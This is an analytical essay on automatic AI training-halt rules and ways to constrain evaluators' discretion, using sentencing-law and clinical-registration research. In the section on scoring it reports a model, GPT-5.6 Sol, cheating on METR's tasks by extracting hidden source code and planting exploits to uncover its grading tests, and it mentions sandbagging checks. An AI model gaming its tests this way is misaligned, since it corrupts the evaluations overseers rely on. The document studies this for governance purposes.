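# Pre-registration, separated duties, random assignment and personal signatures as limits on AI threshold testers

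## Automatic halt rules and the tests that trigger them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a set consequence once someone finds that an AI model has reached it. The ability is usually dangerous, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Under an automatic halt rule, the developer must stop training the model when a certified test result crosses the threshold, and no board, minister or regulator makes any further decision.

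Such a rule needs a test because a large AI model's abilities emerge as it trains on vast quantities of data, rather than being written in line by line. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify*, developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then".

A regulator could avoid having to measure capability by limiting computing power instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would start regulation at a computing threshold, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps of a training run). Computation is fairly easy to count, but it is a rough stand-in for danger because better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations. A capability threshold targets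 the danger directly, but it requires someone to measure what the model can do.

### From the test to the stop

Suppose a law sets a threshold that a model reaches when it can break into a simulated company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and at fixed intervals gives one to an evaluator, the person or organisation that runs the test. The evaluator reports a score. An official compares the score with the threshold and issues a certification, a formal statement of whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer must shut down the training run. The shutdown is automatic, so nobody votes on whether the result is alarming enough or whether a rival would benefit from the delay.

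Automatic halt rules are attractive because they remove the vote on whether to halt. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, a September 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, describes the AI race as a collective action problem in which any company or country that holds back alone risks giving its competitors an advantage. A body that must decide in the middle of such a race will easily find reasons to delay a halt. Legislators who write the rule beforehand make the decision before they face a particular training run and its sunk costs.

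The threshold also has to be set below the level of ability that people fear, or the halt will come after the dangerous model exists. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers' own safety plans try to handle this. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear earlier, and plan to stop when they find one until they have put sufficient precautions in place. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wide enough for a test to be run within it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method exists for predicting the size of the gap, or even whether there is one. An automatic rule has the same weakness, because it can't halt development in time if the test is run too late.

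### Who has proposed a halt, and what the law requires

Barnett and Thiergart come close to proposing a purely automatic halt rule. They suggest that regulation could include "red lines", predefined capability thresholds beyond which development must stop. They also suggest a much less mechanical rule, that development should stop if outside experts judge that the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

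*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. In the mildest, pausing is voluntary and rests on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models, and they pause if any one fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. This last version amounts to an automatic halt rule, provided the law also defines exactly what counts as a discovery.

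The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues makes audits automatic, but not pauses. A model that crosses a compute threshold comes under audit, and state-run AI Safety Institutes evaluate it at intervals during its development. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states that signed the treaty should ensure that development pauses. The institutes judge the risk from mixed evidence, which may include the developer's own argued case for safety.

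Two leading companies moved towards capability limits on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed five principles for legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he favours a law against training or deploying models beyond a certain level of capability without appropriate safeguards, with a regulatory agency setting the thresholds. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the same principle as a power for regulators to block training, which would let them decide each case. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft bill from the company with a trigger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake, and with the Commerce Department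 as in effect the only agency able to stop a model.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News reports that they want companies to prove their safeguards before moving up each tier of capability, but that they do not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related idea, a ceiling on a composite score from many tests, some of which would stay private so that companies could not tune their models to them.

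Other proposals do not use a capability test as the trigger. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit large-scale training and restrict research that advances the most capable systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Such a ban would probably still require testing, since somebody must establish whether a given model is too powerful.

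As of early December 2026, no government appears to have an automatic halt rule in force. American AI legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Six large companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes as still effectively self-regulation. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a reporting line to an independent board committee. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments requires a company to stop training when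 a model reaches a given test score.

Other rules govern who does the testing. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both as signs that outside evaluation has entered regulation. Neither provision requires a halt in response to a test result.

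### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to perform the tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds.

In the network example, the proxy tasks are twenty simulated company networks, each with a file hidden on a protected machine. Using simulations avoids attacking real companies and gives every model the same targets. Barnett and Thiergart require that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the real task. If a model could break into real companies by a route that the simulation lacks, failing the simulation is weak evidence that it can't break into real ones.

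A model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a harness, the software around the model during a test. This harness gives the model a command line, a network scanner and a file for notes, and limits it to 200 actions per attempt. The evaluator then tries to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by testing different instructions on practice networks until the results stop improving. A score can also be too low or too high for reasons unrelated to ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum on practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, lists several checks. Evaluators look at whether the model refused the task or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), which would lower the score, and whether the test questions had leaked into its training data, which would raise it.

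Models do not give the same answer every time, so the evaluator runs each network five times, for a total of 100 attempts. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the hidden file. If 46 attempts succeed, the score is 46%, which is below the 50% threshold, so the official certifies that the model has not reached the threshold and training continues.

If the 100 attempts were independent, a score of 46% would have a standard error of about five percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 36% to 56%, so the true success rate could easily be above 50%. A rule worded only as "at least half" leaves open whether the measured score or the top of that range should count, and in this case that choice determines whether training stops.

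Real assessments vary in effort. The least demanding kind described by Frontier Model Forum compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores close to or above the old one, the developer may check whether it removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from end to end, sometimes with human volunteers who work with and without the model. Frontier Model Forum stresses that expert judgement and wider context enter the analysis after the scores are in, which is sensible when a committee will weigh the results but fits badly with a rule under which the score alone is supposed to trigger a halt.

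### Who tests today

Developers do much of this testing themselves, under safety frameworks they wrote. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published one. The frameworks name capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards. Finding one in a model leads to protective measures or, at some companies, to a second assessment of the risk that remains once protections are in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the developer picks the assessment method for each model. The consequences are mostly conditions for going further, and the company itself judges whether it has met them.

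Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training phase of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted stronger security and alignment (how far the model's aims match its makers' intentions) and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic chose the grounds and length of the delay and can extend it, a freedom that an automatic rule would remove.

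Outside evaluators include private organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own. The companies largely decide when to bring them in. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as using external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI as doing so "when available and feasible". Most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints remotely, without seeing the developer's internal systems, though METR and Redwood Research worked on site for short periods in 2026.

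State institutes form the third group. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and Scholefield and colleagues treat this as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share what they find. The British institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as "a 'certification' function", meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. A halt rule requires only a statement that a model did or did not reach a defined score. But the public would probably read a certificate of "not reached" as an assurance of safety, which the institute said evaluations could not yet provide.

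### The people behind the score

So the automatic rule takes one decision away from a governing body, but people still make many others. In the example, someone chose the twenty networks, the 200-action limit, the instructions and the definition of success. A different reasonable choice on any of these might have raised the result from 46 to 51, and the rule would then have halted the same model.

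The developer also has a stake in how those choices are made. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer wants a high score and spends heavily on better prompts and harnesses to get it. Customers and rivals can catch exaggeration by trying the released model. Under a halt rule, the developer gains from a low score because it lets training continue. A missing tool or a carelessly written prompt then helps the developer, and outsiders will struggle to notice, since the model is unfinished and few of them can use it. Company frameworks already create a milder form of this incentive, as crossing a threshold requires expensive safeguards.

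Scholefield and colleagues report the concern that developers have a conflict of interest when they design and run tests that could reveal risks in their own products. They also report the developers' reply that whoever built a model knows best how to draw out its abilities. Both points are probably right, which is awkward because the party most able to find a model's best performance would also profit from missing it.

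An evaluator's effort matters most when the result is negative. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The inference from failure to safety is sound only if the evaluator made a serious attempt to get the model to succeed. Under a halt rule, the developer benefits from weak testing, because a model that fails the test does not trigger a halt.

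Four remedies aim to limit testers' discretion. Pre-registration means filing a dated test procedure and scoring rules before anyone knows a result, so that nobody can change them unseen. Separation of duties assigns the design of the test, its execution and the certification to different bodies, so that none can settle the outcome alone. Random assignment draws the evaluator for each test from a qualified pool, so that the developer cannot pick a lenient one. A personal signature requirement makes a named official answerable for the certificate.

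## The choices a tester makes, and what it means to remove one

Lawyers have argued about discretion for decades, mostly with judges, police officers and prosecutors in mind, and their definitions also apply well to people who test AI models. The best-known definition comes from the American law professor Kenneth Culp Davis, in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). As Christie (1986) quotes him in *An Essay on Discretion*, officials have discretion if the "effective limits" on their power still let them choose between different actions, or between acting and doing nothing. Because the limits must be effective, a tester's promise to use the best available harness doesn't limit the tester much if nobody will ever inspect the harness.

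The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two weak senses of "discretion" and one strong sense. An official has discretion in the first weak sense when applying a standard takes judgement, as it does for a tester whose halt rule demands "adequate elicitation". An official has it in the second weak sense when nobody can overturn the decision, as with a baseball umpire's ruling at second base. A tester has this kind if nobody may repeat the test. An official has discretion in the strong sense when no standard binds them on the point. If a halt rule does not specify how many attempts the model gets, the tester has strong discretion over the number.

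The legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg, whom Christie also discusses, described the final say as "a right to be wrong without incurring reversal". His example was a 1961 college football game in which the officials gave Notre Dame another kick after time had run out. Notre Dame scored and won 17–15, and the result stood even though everyone agreed that the officials had made a mistake. A mistaken certificate of "not reached" can stand in the same way, because training resumes and a few weeks later the tested model no longer exists unless somebody kept the checkpoint.

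Christie declines to say how small a choice must be before it stops being discretion. He points out that even a clerk filling out a form can choose between block letters and cursive. The line is easier to draw for a halt rule, because only the choices that could change whether training stops matter.

### Hidden discretion, error, fraud and open judgement

Davis's definition is broad enough to include an officer who breaks the rules because nobody will stop him. LibreTexts' *The Ethics Surrounding Discretion* reports a narrower view from the ethicist John Kleinig, who treats an illegal act as a decision to do something forbidden, not as discretion. According to the same page, decisions that officers make in good faith still count as discretion even when they turn out badly. The narrower view is more useful here because it separates discretion, which is choosing between permitted options, from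 fraud, such as a tester inventing a score or swapping in a weaker model.

An error produces a false result that the tester didn't choose and would fix on noticing it, as when a bug in the scoring program marks correct answers as wrong. Open judgement is a choice that the tester records along with the reasons. For example, a panel might write that it left out three tasks because their servers had crashed, so readers know what it did and can disagree.

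Hidden discretion is a permitted choice that leaves no trace in the reported result. A report of "9 tasks solved out of 20" reads the same whether the tester ran the test once or ran it three times and kept the lowest score. If the rules don't mention repeat runs, keeping the lowest score is allowed. A rule against choosing among runs would make it punishable as fraud, but no easier to detect.

In practice the categories blur, since an outsider can rarely tell whether a careless prompt was an honest error or a convenient choice.

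### The choices, from the task list to the certificate

The tester or the test's designer first chooses the tasks. Harder tasks lower every model's score, and the choice of tasks also limits the highest level of ability the test can measure. METR, for example, considers its own software tasks unreliable beyond a certain difficulty, so an official could not use them to certify a threshold above that range.

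Another choice is which version of the model to test. Developers train finished models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a task fails it. An evaluator who receives only the finished model may therefore measure its willingness to comply as much as its ability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The tester also sets how long the model reasons before it acts, which can by itself make a large difference to the result.

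The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

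The reasoning setting also affected the score, but only in the standard harness, where Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. In the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Either harness is a reasonable choice. ARC Prize says that the standard one measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. If a law had set a threshold of 80% on this benchmark, the choice of harness would have decided whether training stopped. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the label soon got lost. The comparison that spread put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6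 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Elicitation is an open-ended search, since nobody can be sure that the next idea wouldn't have worked. OpenAI's engineers looked for better settings because Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores puzzled them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A developer that would have to halt if its model scored too high would have had little reason to look for those settings.

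The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets at each task and what counts as solving it. Whether the model must succeed once or every time largely determines the result. A model that succeeds in 45% of its attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 95% of the time, but in all five only 2% of the time.

Testers also choose which tasks to exclude, and they reasonably drop those affected by server crashes or ambiguous instructions. Suppose training must halt if a model solves at least half the tasks, and the model solves 10 of 20. If the tester drops two of the solved tasks as faulty, the score becomes 8 of 18, or 44%, and training continues. If the model had solved 9 and the tester had dropped two unsolved tasks, the score would have been 9 of 18, and training would have halted.

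When scoring, testers sometimes have to decide whether a success is genuine. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for them. The model Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that would grade it.

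METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. With a threshold of 40 hours, training would therefore have continued under METR's usual method and stopped under either of the others.

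There is a case for each method. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But if the dangerous ability is breaking into computer systems, stealing the answer looks a lot like that ability. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR used open judgement to reach that conclusion, and an automatic rule has no step that allows for it.

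After the test is scored, someone decides whether to compare the measured score or one end of its margin of error with the threshold. Someone also decides whether to rerun the test, perhaps because a network failure interrupted it or because the result was surprising.

The tester's last choice is how to word the certificate. "Has not reached the threshold", "no evidence of having reached it" and "the test could not settle the question" can all describe the same data. The developer may influence this choice. METR's report on Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but it also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public material.

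Honest experts with nothing at stake diverge in the same way. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, relative to light-skinned ones, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor their ratings of the quality of one another's work readily explained the spread. These teams chose only how to analyse the data they were given, whereas a threshold tester also chooses how to produce the data.

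### What the choices do to one halt rule

A small example puts numbers on this. Training halts if a model solves at least 10 of 20 tasks. The model's true success rate is 45%, a little below the line, so each task is like a toss of a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The chance of solving exactly k tasks is

C(20, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 20. For k = 10 there are 184,756 ways, and the chance is 0.159. For 11, 12 and 13 tasks it is 0.119, 0.073 and 0.037, and for 14 or more it adds up to 0.021. The total is 0.409, so a single run halts training 41% of the time even though the model is below the threshold.

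| What the tester does | Working | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test once | 0.409 | 41% |
| Runs it three times and reports the lowest score | 0.409³ | 7% |
| Runs it three times and reports the highest score | 1 − 0.591³ | 79% |
| Builds a better harness that lifts the true rate to 60%, runs once | the same sum with 0.60 and 0.40 | 87% |
| Uses 100 tasks with the line at 50, runs once | sum from 50 to 100 tasks | 18% |
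| Halts only if the bottom of the 95% range is above half | at least 15 of 20 solved | under 1% |
| Halts if the top of the 95% range is above half | at least 6 of 20 solved | 94% |

Only the fourth row changes the model's true rate. In the others it is 45%, but the chance of a halt still ranges from under 1% to 94%.

The "true rate" in the harness row depends on the harness. The same model has a rate of 45% in one harness and 60% in another, and both figures are correct. If the law is meant to cover what the model could do in capable hands, the 60% rate is the relevant one, and a tester who never builds the better harness lets through a model that is over the threshold. Reporting the lowest of three runs would hide less in that case, because a tester who did so with the better harness would still trigger the halt 66% of the time.

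The calculations treat all tasks as equally hard. Real tasks differ, and a model that always solved the same nine and always failed the other eleven would never trigger the halt, no matter how many times anyone ran the test. The 41% is the highest possible chance that a single run triggers the halt when the model's average success rate over the 20 tasks is 45%.

### Removed, relocated and visible

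Judging a remedy requires asking of each choice who makes it, when, what that person knows at the time, and who can see it afterwards. An evaluator who reports the lowest of three runs makes that choice after seeing the scores and knowing which one suits, and nobody else sees it unless an outsider keeps the logs. Test designers choose the tasks much earlier, when they know roughly how models of that generation perform but not how this checkpoint will do, and anyone can examine the list if the designers publish it. In METR's test of Sol, the developer, OpenAI, also influenced the harness by supplying a setup guide for outside assessors along with the model.

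A pre-registered plan works better against selective reporting than against weak testing. A tester has to see three scores to pick the lowest, and by then the plan is fixed. But a tester can know without any results that a poor harness will lower the score, so they can choose one a year in advance and write it into the plan.

A choice is removed when nobody can any longer use it to steer the result. Suppose the rule pools all three runs, so that 30 solved tasks out of 60 trigger the halt, and an outside body keeps a complete log. Nobody can then choose among the runs, and the chance of a halt is about 26% whoever runs the test.

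A choice is relocated when it still affects the result but somebody else makes it, or makes it at another time. If the legislature writes a particular harness into the rule, the drafter of the rule, rather than the evaluator, chooses between a 41% and an 87% chance of a halt. That may well be an improvement, since a drafter who works in public, before the model exists, has less to gain from a particular answer. The pooled rule also relocates a choice, because somebody decided on three runs instead of one or ten.

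The third possibility is that the same person keeps the choice but it becomes visible. This happened in American law with peremptory challenges, which let a lawyer strike potential jurors without giving a reason. As Christie recounts, the Supreme Court in 1965 refused to examine a prosecutor's strikes in an Alabama county where no black person had served on a trial jury since about 1950. From 1986, prosecutors could still strike jurors, but if the circumstances suggested that they had done so because of race, they had to offer a neutral explanation, which a court could reject. California's highest court, which had changed its approach earlier, foresaw the weakness of relying on such explanations and warned trial judges to look out for "sham excuses".

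ARC Prize's two labelled scores make the choice of harness visible in the same sense. This helps readers, who can weigh both scores, but an automatic rule can't use both, so somebody still has to decide which one counts.

Davis proposed confining, structuring and checking discretion. The sociologist Reiss (1970), reviewing his book, summarised these as making rules, opening up the process, and supervising and reviewing decisions. Reiss doubted that they would work as well as Davis hoped. He argued that rules can create discretion as well as limit it, because more detailed rules give officials more provisions to choose from. He guessed that openness was the best protection but also the easiest to get round, because judges and lawyers can settle in chambers what they are supposed to argue in open court. He also complained that Davis had no before-and-after studies of organisations that changed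 how they made decisions. Reiss offered none either, but criminologists later carried some out.

### Does discretion always move somewhere else?

American judges once chose sentences from very wide ranges, such as zero to twenty years. From about 1980, several states and then the federal government adopted sentencing guidelines, which gave judges a narrow range for each combination of offence and criminal record. Prosecutors could still decide what to charge and what to offer in return for a guilty plea.

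Albert Alschuler, a law professor, warned as early as 1978 that this would hand the judges' discretion to prosecutors. *Displaced Discretion*, a study of guidelines in the District of Columbia, credits the scholar McCoy with the phrase "hydraulic displacement of discretion" and mentions a popular comparison with hydraulic brakes. Stephanos Bibas instead compared discretion to toothpaste, which comes out at the prosecutor's end of the tube when the judge's end is squeezed.

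If the theory applied to AI testing, the four remedies could only move a choice elsewhere, not remove it. The evidence for such a strong claim is weaker than its popularity suggests.

*Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) looked for displacement in Minnesota, where it should have been easy to see. The state's guidelines, in force from May 1980, tightly controlled judges' sentencing, including whether to send an offender to prison, but put no limits on prosecutors. Miethe compared 1,273 convicted felons from 1978 with 1,369 from the first eighteen months under the guidelines and 1,738 from the following year, all from the same eight counties. He reasoned that if discretion had moved to prosecutors, they should have bargained more, and an offender's race, sex or employment should have had more influence on who got a deal.

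Neither happened to any great extent. The share of offenders who received some concession went from 76% to 65% and back to 75%, and the average severity of the first charge barely changed. Unemployed defendants became less likely to get a lighter sentence through bargaining, and prosecutors dismissed charges somewhat more often in the last period, but Miethe found no general rise in social bias. He concluded that displacement is "not inevitable". He suggested this was because prosecutors work every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, share their sense of what punishment a crime deserves, and may have expected to be regulated next.

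The study has limits, some of which Miethe acknowledges. It covers a little over two years of the new system in one state, and his statistical models could miss subtle adaptations. He also mainly asked whether prosecutors had become more biased, and they could have gained a great deal of influence without becoming more biased.

Starr and Rehavi (2013) draw this distinction in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*. They argue that federal prosecutors gained hardly any discretion from the guidelines, because they already had almost unlimited discretion. In their view, prosecutors gained power, because the choices they had always made now had more effect on the sentence. In a 1996 survey, about three-quarters of federal judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had the most influence on final sentences.

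Starr and Rehavi then followed federal cases from 2007 to 2009 from arrest to sentence. Black men received sentences about 10% longer than white men with similar arrest offences and records. Between half and all of that gap came from the prosecutor's early decision whether to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence. Prosecutors brought such charges against black defendants nearly twice as often. Starr and Rehavi warn that differences between cases that their data missed may explain some of this, and they don't claim to have proved discrimination. They also found no jump in racial disparity after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, even though judges immediately began to depart from them far more often. The limits on judges here seem to have constrained people who weren't the main source of the disparity.

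Some of the authority moved the other way, to the people who wrote the rules. Stith (2008), in *The Arc of the Pendulum*, notes that early scholars of the federal guidelines focused on how power shifted from judges to the Sentencing Commission, and that attention turned to prosecutors only later.

Few people have tested the theory, though many repeat it confidently. *Displaced Discretion* calls the empirical evidence scarce. *Weighing the Value of the Bargain* (Vance, Bushway and colleagues, 2019) counts only a handful of studies, most of which measure discretion by how often prosecutors bargain over charges. That measure would miss a prosecutor who bargains as often as before but now gets whatever sentence he wants.

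When a rule removes the last choice in a chain, the earlier choices matter more, even if the people making them behave exactly as before. This claim is more defensible than the stronger one that discretion always moves elsewhere. An automatic halt rule is an extreme case because it removes the final decision altogether, so a harness setting that a committee might once have questioned now determines whether training stops.

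Minnesota's prosecutors also worked in front of judges and defence lawyers who knew the cases and could object. An engineer who chooses a harness inside a company has colleagues but usually no opponent, so the restraint Miethe credits would probably be weaker there.

Starr and Rehavi's criticism of earlier sentencing research also applies to auditors. Most of those studies looked for bias in how far judges departed from the sentence the guidelines recommended. That recommendation depended partly on the prosecutor's choice of charge, so the studies missed any bias in that choice. An auditor who checks only whether the official compared the reported score correctly with the threshold would likewise miss a poor harness.

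## Fixing the protocol and analysis plan before the test

To catch a weak harness or a convenient scoring rule, an auditor needs a record of what the tester originally planned to do. Pre-registration creates that record. Before anyone knows a result, the tester files a dated protocol (the written procedure for running the test) and an analysis plan (the written rules for turning raw results into a score and a verdict). Both go where nobody can change them unnoticed.

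Pre-registration is weaker if any part of it is missing. If the plan sits on the tester's own server, the tester can edit it without anyone noticing. If the plan is dated after the first run, the tester may have written it to fit the result. A protocol without an analysis plan leaves open how to treat attempts in which the model cheated, a choice that greatly changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

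### Pre-registration and its near relatives

Economists often call a study pre-registered because it has an entry in a public registry. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) explains that the American Economic Association's registry requires only a few basic details. Researchers may attach an analysis plan, and about half do, but nobody vets it. Such an entry proves that a study exists, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide, but it hardly limits how the researchers analyse their data. Psychologists use the word more strictly, to include an analysis plan, and a halt rule needs pre-registration in this stricter sense.

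For a registered report, a type of journal article, reviewers judge the question and method before they see any results, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the study finds. Journals adopted the format to counter their tendency to prefer positive findings. A halt rule doesn't have that problem, since the law already fixes the consequence of the result, but it could still include early review, while there is time to replace a bad test harness.

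A standard method, such as ARC Prize's standard harness for its game benchmark, makes scores comparable because many testers share it. But a tester who has two accepted methods can run both and report only one. Lodging a plan forces the tester to name one. The plan can be short, because it only has to cite the standard method and settle whatever that method leaves open.

A company that publishes a capability threshold commits itself to a level of ability and to some consequence, but not to a test. A threshold of "half of all attempts", for example, doesn't specify which attempts, in which harness, or who counts them.

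### Writing and lodging a plan for a halt test

The table shows entries that a tight plan might contain for the network test, in which a model attacks twenty simulated company networks five times each and training halts if at least half of the attempts succeed. Several entries follow the templates proposed in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026).

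| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | The first checkpoint after each tenth of the planned training computation, with no safeguards active |
| Tasks | The twenty networks, by version number |
| Harness | The exact software version, with a command line, a network scanner, a notes file and 200 actions per attempt |
| Prompts and settings | The full text of every instruction, and the reasoning setting |
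| Attempts | Five per network, 100 in total, one run only |
| Success | The model returns the contents of the hidden file, by whatever route |
| Lost attempts | One rerun with identical settings; after a second crash the attempt is void |
| Verdict | Halt if the measured score on valid attempts is 50% or more |
| Failed test | If more than five attempts are void, training waits for a new test |

The tester can't name a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet, so the plan needs a rule for picking one. Thomas and colleagues advise making such a rule precise enough for a third party to apply it to any new model. Vaccaro asks for the full text of the prompts, not a summary, because small wording changes can alter how a model behaves. The last row is needed because a broken test would otherwise help the developer, since there would be no result to certify and training would carry on.

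The tester then has to lodge the plan somewhere. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked psychologists' plans in *Comparing dream to reality* and accepted only documents that were permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, held by a third party and clearly the final version. A regulator could run a registry that meets most of these conditions. Making the plan fully public is harder, because a developer could train its model on the published networks. A sealed commitment, which stays secret but can later be proved unchanged, partly solves this.

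If a tester corrects a mistake in the plan before the test runs, the registry keeps the old version beside the new one, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. If somebody has already seen a score, the change is a deviation from the plan, and the report has to list it as one. Claesen and colleagues found a paper whose plans had so many versions and partial updates that they couldn't reconstruct the final ones, so a halt rule should set a date after which a plan is frozen.

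The report keeps planned and exploratory findings apart. Suppose the registered run gives 46%, and the tester then tries a better harness and gets 60%. The second figure goes into a separate part of the report, and under a strict rule it can't stop the training. That is uncomfortable, because an official would be certifying that the model had not reached a threshold the tester had just seen it cross. The law could let such a finding trigger a fresh registered test within days, but the developer's own staff would then have good reason not to try the better harness.

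A plan that allows only one run prevents the tester from choosing among three runs, provided the tester follows it. Whoever writes the plan chooses the harness, so it matters a good deal whether that is the developer or someone else.

### Does registration change results?

Large heart trials reported far fewer successes from about the time registration was introduced. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the American heart institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result the trial set out to measure, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

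Kaplan and Irvin think that the earlier investigators could measure many things and then present the most successful as the main result. Their best support is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without a declared primary outcome, almost half of them might have been able to claim a success. The evidence also counts against some other explanations for the difference between earlier and later trials. Later trials used a placebo about as often as earlier ones (64% against 60%), so they weren't tested against active treatments more often, and trials of this size rarely go unpublished.

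Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which may mean that researchers had fewer good drugs to test. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 2000, when the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of these trials had probably started before they could be registered, so registration before a trial starts can't fully explain the change. The general tightening of trial reporting in those years may explain some of it.

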